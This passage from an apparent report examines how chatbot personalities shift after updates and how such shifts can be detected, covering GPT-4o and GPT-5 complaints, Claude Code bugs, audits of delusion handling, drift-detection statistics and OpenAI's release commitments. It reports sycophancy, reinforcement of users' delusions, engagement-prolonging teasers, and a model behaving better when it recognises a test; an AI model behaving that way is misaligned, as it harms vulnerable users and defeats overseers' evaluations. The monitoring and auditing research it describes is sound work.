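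| 24 November 2026 | ChatGPT: trial merging Chat and Work | Merger yes, loss of personality unclear | Merger yes | Users in the trial | Trial still running at the end of November |

### The colder GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5's downgrades* describes thousands of complaints on Reddit and elsewhere. One popular post objected to short replies with less "personality". Another user found GPT-4o better for brainstorming because it could explore two ideas in turn and connect them. GPT-5 got stuck on the first idea, the user said, though they had no complaint about its reasoning in mathematics or engineering.

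The volume of complaints is a poor measure of how cold GPT-5 was. The popular post also objected that paying users hit their message limits within an hour and could no longer choose an older model. Users angry about those changes had a reason to judge the new model's manner harshly too. Users also disagreed about how the manner had changed. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”*, a French article from March 2026, they found GPT-5 both more robotic and more obsequious than GPT-4o.

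OpenAI chose to replace GPT-4o, but it is unclear whether it wanted GPT-5 to be as terse as users found it. Distinguishing an unpopular decision from an unintended shift requires knowing what the developer was aiming for before the launch. If answers became a third shorter, for example, users would be complaining about a deliberate choice if OpenAI had wanted that length, but about a shift that testing missed if it had wanted no change.

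OpenAI gave Plus subscribers GPT-4o back and kept it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. That suited people who preferred the old manner, without changing GPT-5. But GPT-4o had a history of sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering advice more highly even when it makes them less willing to repair a relationship. The complaints show that many users liked the old model better, but it may not have been better for them.

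### Therapeutic tone and teasers

By early 2026 many users found ChatGPT too quick to comfort them. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* gives examples such as "First of all — you're not broken" and constant reminders to take a breath. People who only wanted information said this made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 3 March OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said "reduces the cringe".

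This was the company's third adjustment to ChatGPT's tone in six weeks. It had edited the system prompt on 22 January to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and updated the model on 10 February to make its answers "more measured and grounded in tone".

OpenAI has not explained where the therapeutic tone came from. It may have come from an update on 3 October 2025 that trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services. If later models learned this behavior too broadly, they would comfort people who weren't upset.

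That could easily happen. Suppose 1 message in 200 comes from someone in distress, and the model gives a soothing reply to 95% of those messages but also to 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, about 48 of the 50 from people in distress would get a soothing reply, and so would about 498 of the other 9,950. More than nine in ten soothing replies would therefore go to people who did not need one. A test made up only of messages from people in distress would miss these unneeded replies, so the developer also has to test ordinary questions.

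OpenAI acknowledged in its release note that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks". The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* reports OpenAI's claim that hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. The release note has no similar figure for tone, or for how well the less soothing model handles people who really are in distress.

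GPT-5.3 Instant also often used irritating teasers, such as "You'll never believe…", to tempt users to continue. On 16 March, 13 days after the release, OpenAI updated the model to use fewer of them. By then, TechRadar had published instructions for suppressing them, and its French article describes them as a way to prolong conversations.

OpenAI has not said that it wanted longer conversations, and the teasers could have arisen without anyone intending them. A teaser invites another message, so an A/B test that counts extra messages as success will favour a model that uses teasers, even if users get nothing from the extra exchange. This is plausible because OpenAI compares versions partly by usage patterns, but it has not published the results for GPT-5.3.

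OpenAI has also changed direction on smaller points of style. In January 2025 it advertised more emoji in GPT-4o, and two months later it said early testers were finding fewer. In October 2026 it was reducing flattery again, this time in the GPT-6 model for free users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI seems to adjust tone largely by releasing a version and seeing what people dislike about it.

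### The Chat and Work merger

ChatGPT had a Chat tab for ordinary conversation and a Work tab for longer tasks with files and research. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT's Big Change* reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI began merging them for a small group of Pro subscribers and asked for feedback. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes one of these subscribers in its title. The same person complained that casual conversation now came with constant "would you like me to…" offers, similar to a habit OpenAI had tried to reduce in March.

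TechRadar's AI editor, who did not yet have the merged version, asked "How are you?" in each of the old modes. In Work mode, ChatGPT replied that it was doing well and was glad to hear from him. In Chat mode, it added a smiley and a joke about the week's AI news, and asked how he was. One answer from each mode is very little evidence, but the difference illustrates what Chat users feared losing.

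Merging two tabs can change an assistant's personality without any new training, because the tabs may use different models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that the GPT-6 models released in Work in September were separate from those in Chat. When OpenAI added GPT-6 to Chat on 7 October, it left the Work models unchanged. A user moved from Chat to the merged version could therefore get a different model, different standing instructions or both. TechRadar found that testers could still get something like the old Chat by choosing "Latest" in the model menu, which suggests that their saved preferences did not account for the whole change.

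As with GPT-5, the complaints covered more than tone. The merger also combined usage limits, so a subscriber who spent a day writing code would have less left for conversation, except with the Instant model. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026) reports objections mostly about those limits. OpenAI also planned to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from Chat on 23 December, and one person TechRadar quotes asked the company to keep that model until it had a decent replacement.

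The merger was intentional, but OpenAI has not said whether it wanted the more businesslike manner. This time it heard complaints from a small group before the wider rollout planned for December, whereas with GPT-5 it removed GPT-4o before it knew how many people would object. Mint adds that Anthropic merged Claude's chat with Cowork, its tool for office tasks, in September 2026, so the same question could arise there.

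### Less effort from the same model

Deliberate and accidental changes to a model can look similar to users. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI made several cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time, some deliberately and one by mistake, but its model release notes had no entry for that day. OpenAI listed the cuts on 4 February, when it restored Extended, and added that it had shortened Standard again the day before. For 25 days, users who noticed shallower answers could not have learned from the notes that anything had changed, or whether OpenAI had intended it.

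OpenAI has not said who discovered the mistake. The company sets thinking time and could record the average for each setting, so an automatic alert should have detected the drop within a day or two.

Claude Code had three separate problems in the spring of 2026. One was the lower default effort. Another came from a change Anthropic made on 26 March to speed up sessions left idle for over an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. The new code should have deleted old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

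The third problem was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of tests had found nothing wrong. After complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

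None of this involved retraining, but users could not have known that. Each problem affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic's staff and tests could not reproduce the problems at first. The company says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

The faults of August 2025 had been just as confusing. One of them sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after an unrelated change the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. According to Anthropic, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up messages. One person could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*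 notes that similar complaints had surfaced in August 2024.

Even an announced change can be hard to interpret. When Claude Fable 5 returned in mid-2026 after a 19-day suspension, Anthropic said it had added a classifier, a program that blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and warned that it might stop some legitimate coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a benchmark group called BridgeMind then found that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. The group said that many tasks were going to an older model, Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified the figures, but if BridgeMind is right, the lower score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

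### What monitoring can catch

The o4-mini rollback is the only case in which automated monitoring detected the change first. OpenAI had deployed a new snapshot of this small reasoning model to improve the length of its answers. Less than a week later, on 6 June 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing the snapshot because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not define the term, but a content flag is presumably a mark that an automatic filter puts on text that may break the company's rules.

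The model's personality may not have changed much. If the new answers were longer, the filter had more text it could wrongly flag. If it wrongly flags one paragraph in 1,000, it would flag about 0.3% of three-paragraph answers and about 0.5% of five-paragraph answers, with no change in tone. OpenAI did not say whether the answers had become longer or shorter, or what the flagged text contained.

Monitoring caught this problem quickly because OpenAI already counted flags. The same count would probably have missed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because a model congratulating someone on stopping their medication doesn't look like prohibited content.

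Developers often add a check only after the failure it would have detected. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters when it deploys a change. OpenAI also started counting creature words only after the habit of using them had appeared. Such checks are useful if the same fault returns, but the next fault will probably be different.

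Developers can detect only changes in what they measure, but they don't have to predict each quirk to measure it. The before-and-after word count that would have suited the goblins could also cover phrases, and might well have flagged "If you want…" in March 2026. It would also produce false alarms. Comparing 10,000 phrases at a 1% significance threshold would show about 100 apparent changes by chance, and any real update will harmlessly change how often the model uses many phrases, so someone still has to decide which changes matter. Counting phrases would also miss a model that encourages people's anger in ordinary words.

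Complaints have a different weakness because people mostly report answers they dislike. The users in these cases objected to coldness, condescension, teasers and forgetfulness, but few would complain about subtle flattery.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

A shift becomes public only if someone notices it and the developer or a journalist publishes an account. The ten cases therefore can't show how often updates change an assistant's personality, or which company's assistant is the most stable. If one company discloses half of its shifts and another discloses a tenth, the first will appear to have five times as many even if both had the same number. All ten cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is no evidence that Google's or xAI's assistants have changed less.

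The correction times are also biased. The average among known cases is shorter than the true average because it leaves out shifts that nobody has noticed.

Some complaints may be about real changes that developers never explain. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, writes that over a few weeks Claude increasingly misread his intentions and suspected him of asking about something nefarious. A new model, a stricter filter, an edited system prompt or a run of bad luck could have given him that impression. He could not tell which without an explanation from Anthropic or a record of how Claude had answered the same prompts before.

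Users can't always confirm or rule out a change in tone from the release notes either. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed. When it updated GPT-4o mini that November, it wrote only that it had updated the model.

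## Can people outside the company detect that a model has changed?

If someone saved a model's answers before a change, outsiders can often detect the change, and some methods cost very little. Showing that a particular trait, such as sycophancy, has changed takes far more answers, and finding the cause is harder still. The clearest published example is an audit that used only 14 opening prompts but found that GPT-5 was much less likely to encourage delusional ideas in October 2025 than in August.

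### How many answers a comparison needs

A difference between a model's answers on two dates means little unless you know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts by hand through Claude's web interface, three to five times each. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a sign of silent changes to Anthropic's infrastructure.

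The change could easily have been chance. If Sonnet 4 had always made this mistake in 20% of its answers, there would be about a 22% chance that all five runs passed on one day and at least one failed on the next. With 25 prompts, a few such reversals would be unsurprising. Chishti and colleagues list ordinary randomness among the possible causes.

Detecting small shifts in personality requires much larger samples. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 10% of a set of test prompts, and an update raises the rate to 13%. A tester who collected 100 answers from each version could not tell that the model had changed, because two batches of 100 answers from the same version would differ by 3 points or more about half the time.

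The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent answers a tester needs from each version is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 10% and 13%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 answers per version. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a shift half as large takes nearly four times as many answers.

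Tracking rare behaviour also takes many answers. Jerry Kaplan calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per version. Answers to six wordings of one question do not count as six independent answers. In Kaplan's data, this overlap multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, the example would need more than 5,300 answers instead of 1,770.

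Testers can reduce the number of prompts they need by sending the same ones to both versions and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Some prompts produce flattery much more often than others, and pairing removes most of that variation. If the two versions' answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, about 890 prompts would be enough to tell a 10% flattery rate from a 13% rate.

Pairing only works if the old version is still available or someone kept its answers.

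### An audit of ChatGPT in long conversations

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracies, and the rest covered subjects such as AI consciousness and half-formed scientific theories.

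Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting person who could be led into delusional thinking but would not start it. Each opening message started four conversations, one with each of the two OpenAI models in ChatGPT and one with each through the API. Research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next.

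Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four positive behaviours (pushing back, calming the conversation, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help) and four negative ones (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the human graders' average total per turn.

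| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its negative score was 72% higher, and it hardly ever suggested outside help. Most researchers test through the API because they can automate it, which in this case would have misled them about how the model behaved in ChatGPT.

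Kirgis and colleagues also report a smaller difference in the opposite direction for GPT-5, with worse behaviour in ChatGPT, but the evidence is weak. The negative scores differ by 0.31 (standard error about 0.77) and the positive scores by 1.83 (standard error about 1.04), so chance could account for either difference.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the API alias gpt-5-chat-latest points to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT uses. Even if it does, ChatGPT's system prompt, tools and safety filters could make it behave differently from the API. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT may move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and there is no indication that this happens through the API. The researchers also reached the API through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which could introduce further differences.

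Averages over a whole conversation hid some differences between the models. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for the first five turns and began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. A tester who sent only single questions would have missed the escalation.

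### GPT-5's reversal between August and October 2025

SpiralBench had tested the same two API aliases in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched. Kirgis and colleagues compared those results with their own from early October, using only the 14 opening messages that both had run. In August, GPT-5's negative score was roughly ten times its positive score. By October, its positive score was much larger than its negative score.

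The best explanation for the difference in GPT-5's scores is a real change in what the GPT-5 alias served. A different project made the August run, so some of the difference might come from procedure. But GPT-4o's scores were about the same in both runs, and a different simulated user or a stricter grader should have changed both models' scores. The two projects also shared much of their code, and Sam Paech, who created SpiralBench, co-wrote the audit.

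The size of the reversal is less certain because GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison. The human graders scored only the October conversations, where GPT-5's positive score was 2.6 times its negative score. This ratio is consistent with the direction of the change but is well short of tenfold.

The human graders also often disagreed with each other. Across all eight behaviours, the correlation between their scores for the same turn was 0.41. It was 0.68 for suggestions of outside help but only 0.21 for sycophancy, so the audit is much better evidence about the former than about sycophancy. Each grader scored 1,120 replies, but replies within a conversation depend on one another, so there are only 14 independent conversations for each combination of model and interface. That is enough to detect a reversal like GPT-5's, but far too few to detect a rise from 10% to 13%.

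OpenAI may well have announced the cause, because its 3 October update on handling users in distress came out at about the time of the second run. If the alias already pointed to the updated GPT-5 Instant when Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests, the update would explain why GPT-5 now offered more help and encouraged fewer delusions, and the reversal would be a deliberate improvement. An outsider with only the two sets of scores could not have told whether the change was deliberate.

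### Calibrating a test on known changes

To find out how far such tests can be trusted, Kaplan ran one on models he had changed himself. He used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, to check whether the model would decline resources, access or independence that its task did not require. A third model labelled each answer as aligned or not.

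He first ran what he calls a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise. Across 40 combinations of model, training and settings, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two, the number expected by chance. The grading model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. Most of the noise therefore came from the models being tested, and adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better grader.

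Kaplan used the null test to determine the smallest shift his test could reliably detect. This was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, because Qwen then gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. He also found that an unmodified model's scores could differ by up to about 3 points between servers, which matters for outsiders because they can't choose the server that answers them.

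Kaplan then trained the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each model with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from the side effects of fine-tuning. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model gave the aligned answer about self-interest.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
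|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, the test detected no change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Someone testing in that mode would have concluded that the model trained on 75% harmful answers was unchanged, although its alignment had fallen 30 points when measured with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of that model's shift.

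The cause of this effect is unclear, but Kaplan suggests two main explanations. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than the answers it gives after thinking. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the developer's original safety training. Qwen's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was not simply reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then hiding it.

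If commercial models behave the same way, a change in settings could expose the effects of training done months earlier. Switching reasoning off would be the riskiest change. Shortening it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, would probably expose much less, because in Kaplan's tests a little reasoning hid nearly as much as a lot. Outsiders who want to know what an update did should test the model at several effort settings, including none if the provider allows it.

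Kaplan's preliminary run also supports scoring each trait separately. After fully harmful training, the average across seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan did not test a provider's update or any commercial model, and sycophancy appeared only in the preliminary run. His questions were also easy to recognise as tests. Two other models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. That did not seem to affect his results, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass no matter how many questions a tester asks.

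### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

An outsider can compare a model's whole answers rather than measure one chosen trait. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to two endpoints (the addresses where programs send their requests), collects several answers to each prompt, and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

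Their test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues found that a simple one works well, based on how many positions in the two texts have different characters. The tester calculates the average similarity between pairs of answers from the first endpoint, between pairs from the second, and between pairs that mix the two. The test statistic is:

average within the first + average within the second − 2 × average between the two

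If both endpoints serve the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. Suppose the averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, so the result is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.06. To judge whether 0.06 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often chance produces a result at least that high.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations Gao and colleagues tried. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The companies running those 11 endpoints may, for example, have compressed the model to save money, which changes its output slightly.

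Llama is a convenient case because anyone can download the genuine model and use it as the reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a local copy of the genuine model. Its method avoids unusual request patterns because a dishonest provider could recognise them and answer with the genuine model. Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-4o or GPT-5, so the only reference is the endpoint's own earlier answers. Those can show that the endpoint has changed since a given date, but not whether it served the right model to begin with.

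For monitoring over time, cost matters most, because someone has to run the test every day on many models. Two methods make this much cheaper:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token of output and record the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. By averaging these over repeated requests, they can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This works only with providers that reveal the probabilities.
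- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's most likely next token. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones, and they found border inputs easily for most of the endpoints they tested.

Border inputs work because lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, magnifies the effect of small differences between tokens' internal scores. At temperature *T*, if one token's score exceeds another's by *d*, the model is e^(*d*/*T*) times as likely to choose it. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update gives one of them an advantage of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the split between them shifts from 50–50 to about 52–48, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.1, it shifts to about 73–27, and a few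 dozen requests would probably reveal the change.

### What a detected difference leaves open

These tests show that a model's output has changed, but not whether the model has become more sycophantic, started using shorter sentences or begun to mention goblins. The change they detect might be too small for any user to notice, such as the effect of a single step of fine-tuning. A test that compares characters may measure a large change when a model adopts a new style of bullet point, which alters a lot of text, but very little change when it starts praising bad decisions in otherwise familiar prose.

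A difference that outsiders detect may not come from a new model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit designed to detect substituted models on several kinds of change. The audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort changed, from minimal to high. If a new model and a new effort setting were equally likely beforehand, a flag would raise the probability of a new model only from 50% to 56%.

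The same audit estimates what share of requests a different model is answering. This estimate separates the two cases better. It averaged 53% for a real substitution, when the correct figure was 100%, and 14% for a change in effort, when the correct figure was zero.

A sensible approach would combine the two kinds of test. Testers could run a cheap monitor every day on a fixed alias and, if it raised an alarm, ask a larger set of questions about sycophancy, warmth and effort that they had already asked the old version. Outsiders who had done this in March 2025 might have noticed GG, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that preceded the April update.

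These methods don't work very well on the ChatGPT app. Someone testing the app can't fix the temperature or see token probabilities, and Kirgis and colleagues had to copy messages by hand, which limited them to 28 conversations in ChatGPT. Memory also makes changes harder to detect, because two users of the same version may get different answers. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that discloses in its API responses how it routed a request, so outsiders can't look that up either.

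### A disputed change behind a dated GPT-4o snapshot

A change to a dated snapshot would be more worrying than a change behind an alias. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have found one in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, based on eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June, but the evidence that the snapshot itself changed is poor.

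Liu was studying GPT-4o as a judge of another model's work. In each round, a program picked one of 11 prompting strategies, such as "solve step by step", and had a DeepSeek model use it to answer a question. GPT-4o compared that answer with one written under a standard strategy. The program then became more likely to pick the same strategy again if its answer had won, and less likely if it had lost. Liu trained the program first on one type of task and then on another, and measured how much the first stage affected the strategies it ended up with. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

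In May the scores averaged 1.176 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, with the same procedure and model name, all eight scores were exactly 0. Liu concluded that the "only plausible explanation is a silent model update". The difference between the batches is far too large to be due to chance, but a significance test cannot show what caused it.

The exact zeros point to a fault in the experiment. The program picks strategies at random, so two training runs should almost never end with identical preferences, even if GPT-4o had no preferences of its own. Liu's baseline with a random judge produced clearly uneven preferences. Eight zeros in a row suggest that the program was not learning at all, perhaps because its requests were failing or it could not read GPT-4o's verdicts. Liu also got zeros in a separate calibration experiment with GPT-4o and excluded them as a "data artifact".

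An update could still have been responsible if it had changed the format of GPT-4o's verdicts so that the program could no longer read them. But that would not show whether GPT-4o now preferred different answers.

Liu also sent the requests through a proxy called api2d rather than directly to OpenAI. The proxy could have changed GPT-4o's settings, had a temporary fault or served another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers both full substitution and mixed routing, in which a reseller sends only some requests to a different model. Swapping seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *影子API模型欺诈研究* (roughly, "research into model fraud by shadow APIs") audited three of them and found that 45.83% of the tests designed to identify the model failed to confirm the advertised one.

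A later result makes a lasting change to the snapshot even less likely. On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment with five runs through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, with an average of 1.254 and no zeros. If OpenAI had permanently altered the snapshot, these runs should have shown no effect either. Liu's explanation can be right only if OpenAI changed the model and then changed it back, or if the two services were serving different versions under the same name.

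Liu calls a run through DMXAPI an official API replication in one part of the paper, but writes in another that official replication "was not attempted". Someone could test the claim properly by running the experiment on two dates through OpenAI's own API, keeping GPT-4o's raw verdicts and using a second dated snapshot as a control. Even a confirmed difference would concern GPT-4o's preferences as a judge, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether its manner towards users had changed.

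## What do developers now test and disclose when they change a personality?

OpenAI tests and publishes more about its updates than it did in April 2025. It now issues safety reports for some small updates as well as for big launches, and in September 2026 it held back a model partly because the model was less honest with users. Its record on tone is weaker. When it released an update in October 2026 to make ChatGPT less flattering, press accounts of the test results reported the loss in accuracy but gave no figure for flattery. None of the nine providers examined in 2026 let outsiders confirm that the model they were using was the one the provider had tested.

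### What OpenAI promised

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to change how it released updates. These were the main commitments:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could all block a release, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.
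- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process.
- Spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase and give feedback before launch.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's release notes to see whether it keeps its promise about announcements. Most of the other promises concern internal decisions, which outsiders can see only when OpenAI publishes test results or cancels a release. OpenAI also set no thresholds. It promised to "formally consider" personality as a reason to block a launch, so it could still launch a model after a bad result.

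### Tests for sycophancy and distress

OpenAI acted on sycophancy within a few months. The GPT-5 System Card of August 2025 included a sycophancy evaluation, on which GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with the model.)

OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers the update of 3 October 2025, which trained GPT-5 to handle users in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with that work, and OpenAI says it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

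OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Testing on such cases is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can exaggerate an improvement. If two equally good versions each gave a bad answer to a random 10% of prompts, and a tester kept only the prompts on which the old version failed, the new version would fail on about 10% of those and look ten times better. Real failures are less random, so the bias is smaller. A test set built from old failures will also miss any problem that only the new version has. At least some of the improvement OpenAI measured was probably real, because Kirgis and colleagues found a large improvement in GPT-5 at about the same time with different prompts.

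A year later the list of tests was longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published on 7 October, has separate sections on health, mental health, hallucinations, cases that users had flagged, and deceptive behaviour towards users. One of the mental health tests uses adversarial simulated users, an approach like that of Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has most of the same sections.

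The choice of test settings has also improved. OpenAI ran all the safety evaluations for its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because those account for the vast majority of use. Kaplan's experiments suggest another good reason for this choice, since even a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change in his models.

Comparing one card with the next is still difficult because the tests change as well as the models. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the GPT-6 Astra card. On 22 September 2026, it corrected the model's HealthBench scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted. The same day, it reported updating some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend, and adding Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, readers could not tell whether a different score for the next model came from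 a change in the model or in the test.

### Announcements of subtle changes

OpenAI's notices have become more informative since the vague one for HH. Its model release notes list five changes to ChatGPT's tone or style between January and May 2026. The latest, on 28 May, was meant to make GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in conversation, with fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullet points. A user who noticed any of these changes could have looked up its date and purpose, but not its size, because none of the entries includes a measurement of tone.

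The public record of these changes has gaps. OpenAI disclosed the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time 25 days late. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 to give shorter and more direct answers. OpenAI explained that update in a blog post and a system card, but its model release notes had no entry for it about two weeks later. OpenAI also keeps a separate log for the ChatGPT app, so someone checking whether ChatGPT has changed may have to look in four places.

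OpenAI has mostly not kept its promise to explain known limitations, at least in these notes. Between May 2025 and August 2026, only two entries had a section on limitations, both from June 2025. One listed features missing from the reasoning model o3-pro. In the other, OpenAI warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch. The five entries on tone in 2026 have nothing similar.

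Software developers sometimes get more useful notice than ChatGPT users do. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a guide in which OpenAI calls that model "more concise and direct by default than earlier models" and suggests that developers reconsider instructions such as "be concise". Such an instruction, if written for a wordier model, could make the new one leave things out. Most of the entries for ChatGPT users don't explain both how a model's manner has changed and what users might do about it.

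### Alpha tests and spot checks

There is little public evidence about the other two promises. OpenAI's model release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 mention no opt-in alpha phase. The closest known example is the November 2026 trial of the merged Chat and Work tabs, but it is unclear whether the participating subscribers had volunteered.

An alpha phase would help mainly because people could explain what they disliked, which a thumbs-down doesn't record. But people who volunteer to try an unfinished model are probably enthusiasts, and few of them will be in a mental health crisis. An alpha test might have produced complaints about HH's extravagant praise without showing how the model affected someone who had stopped taking their medication.

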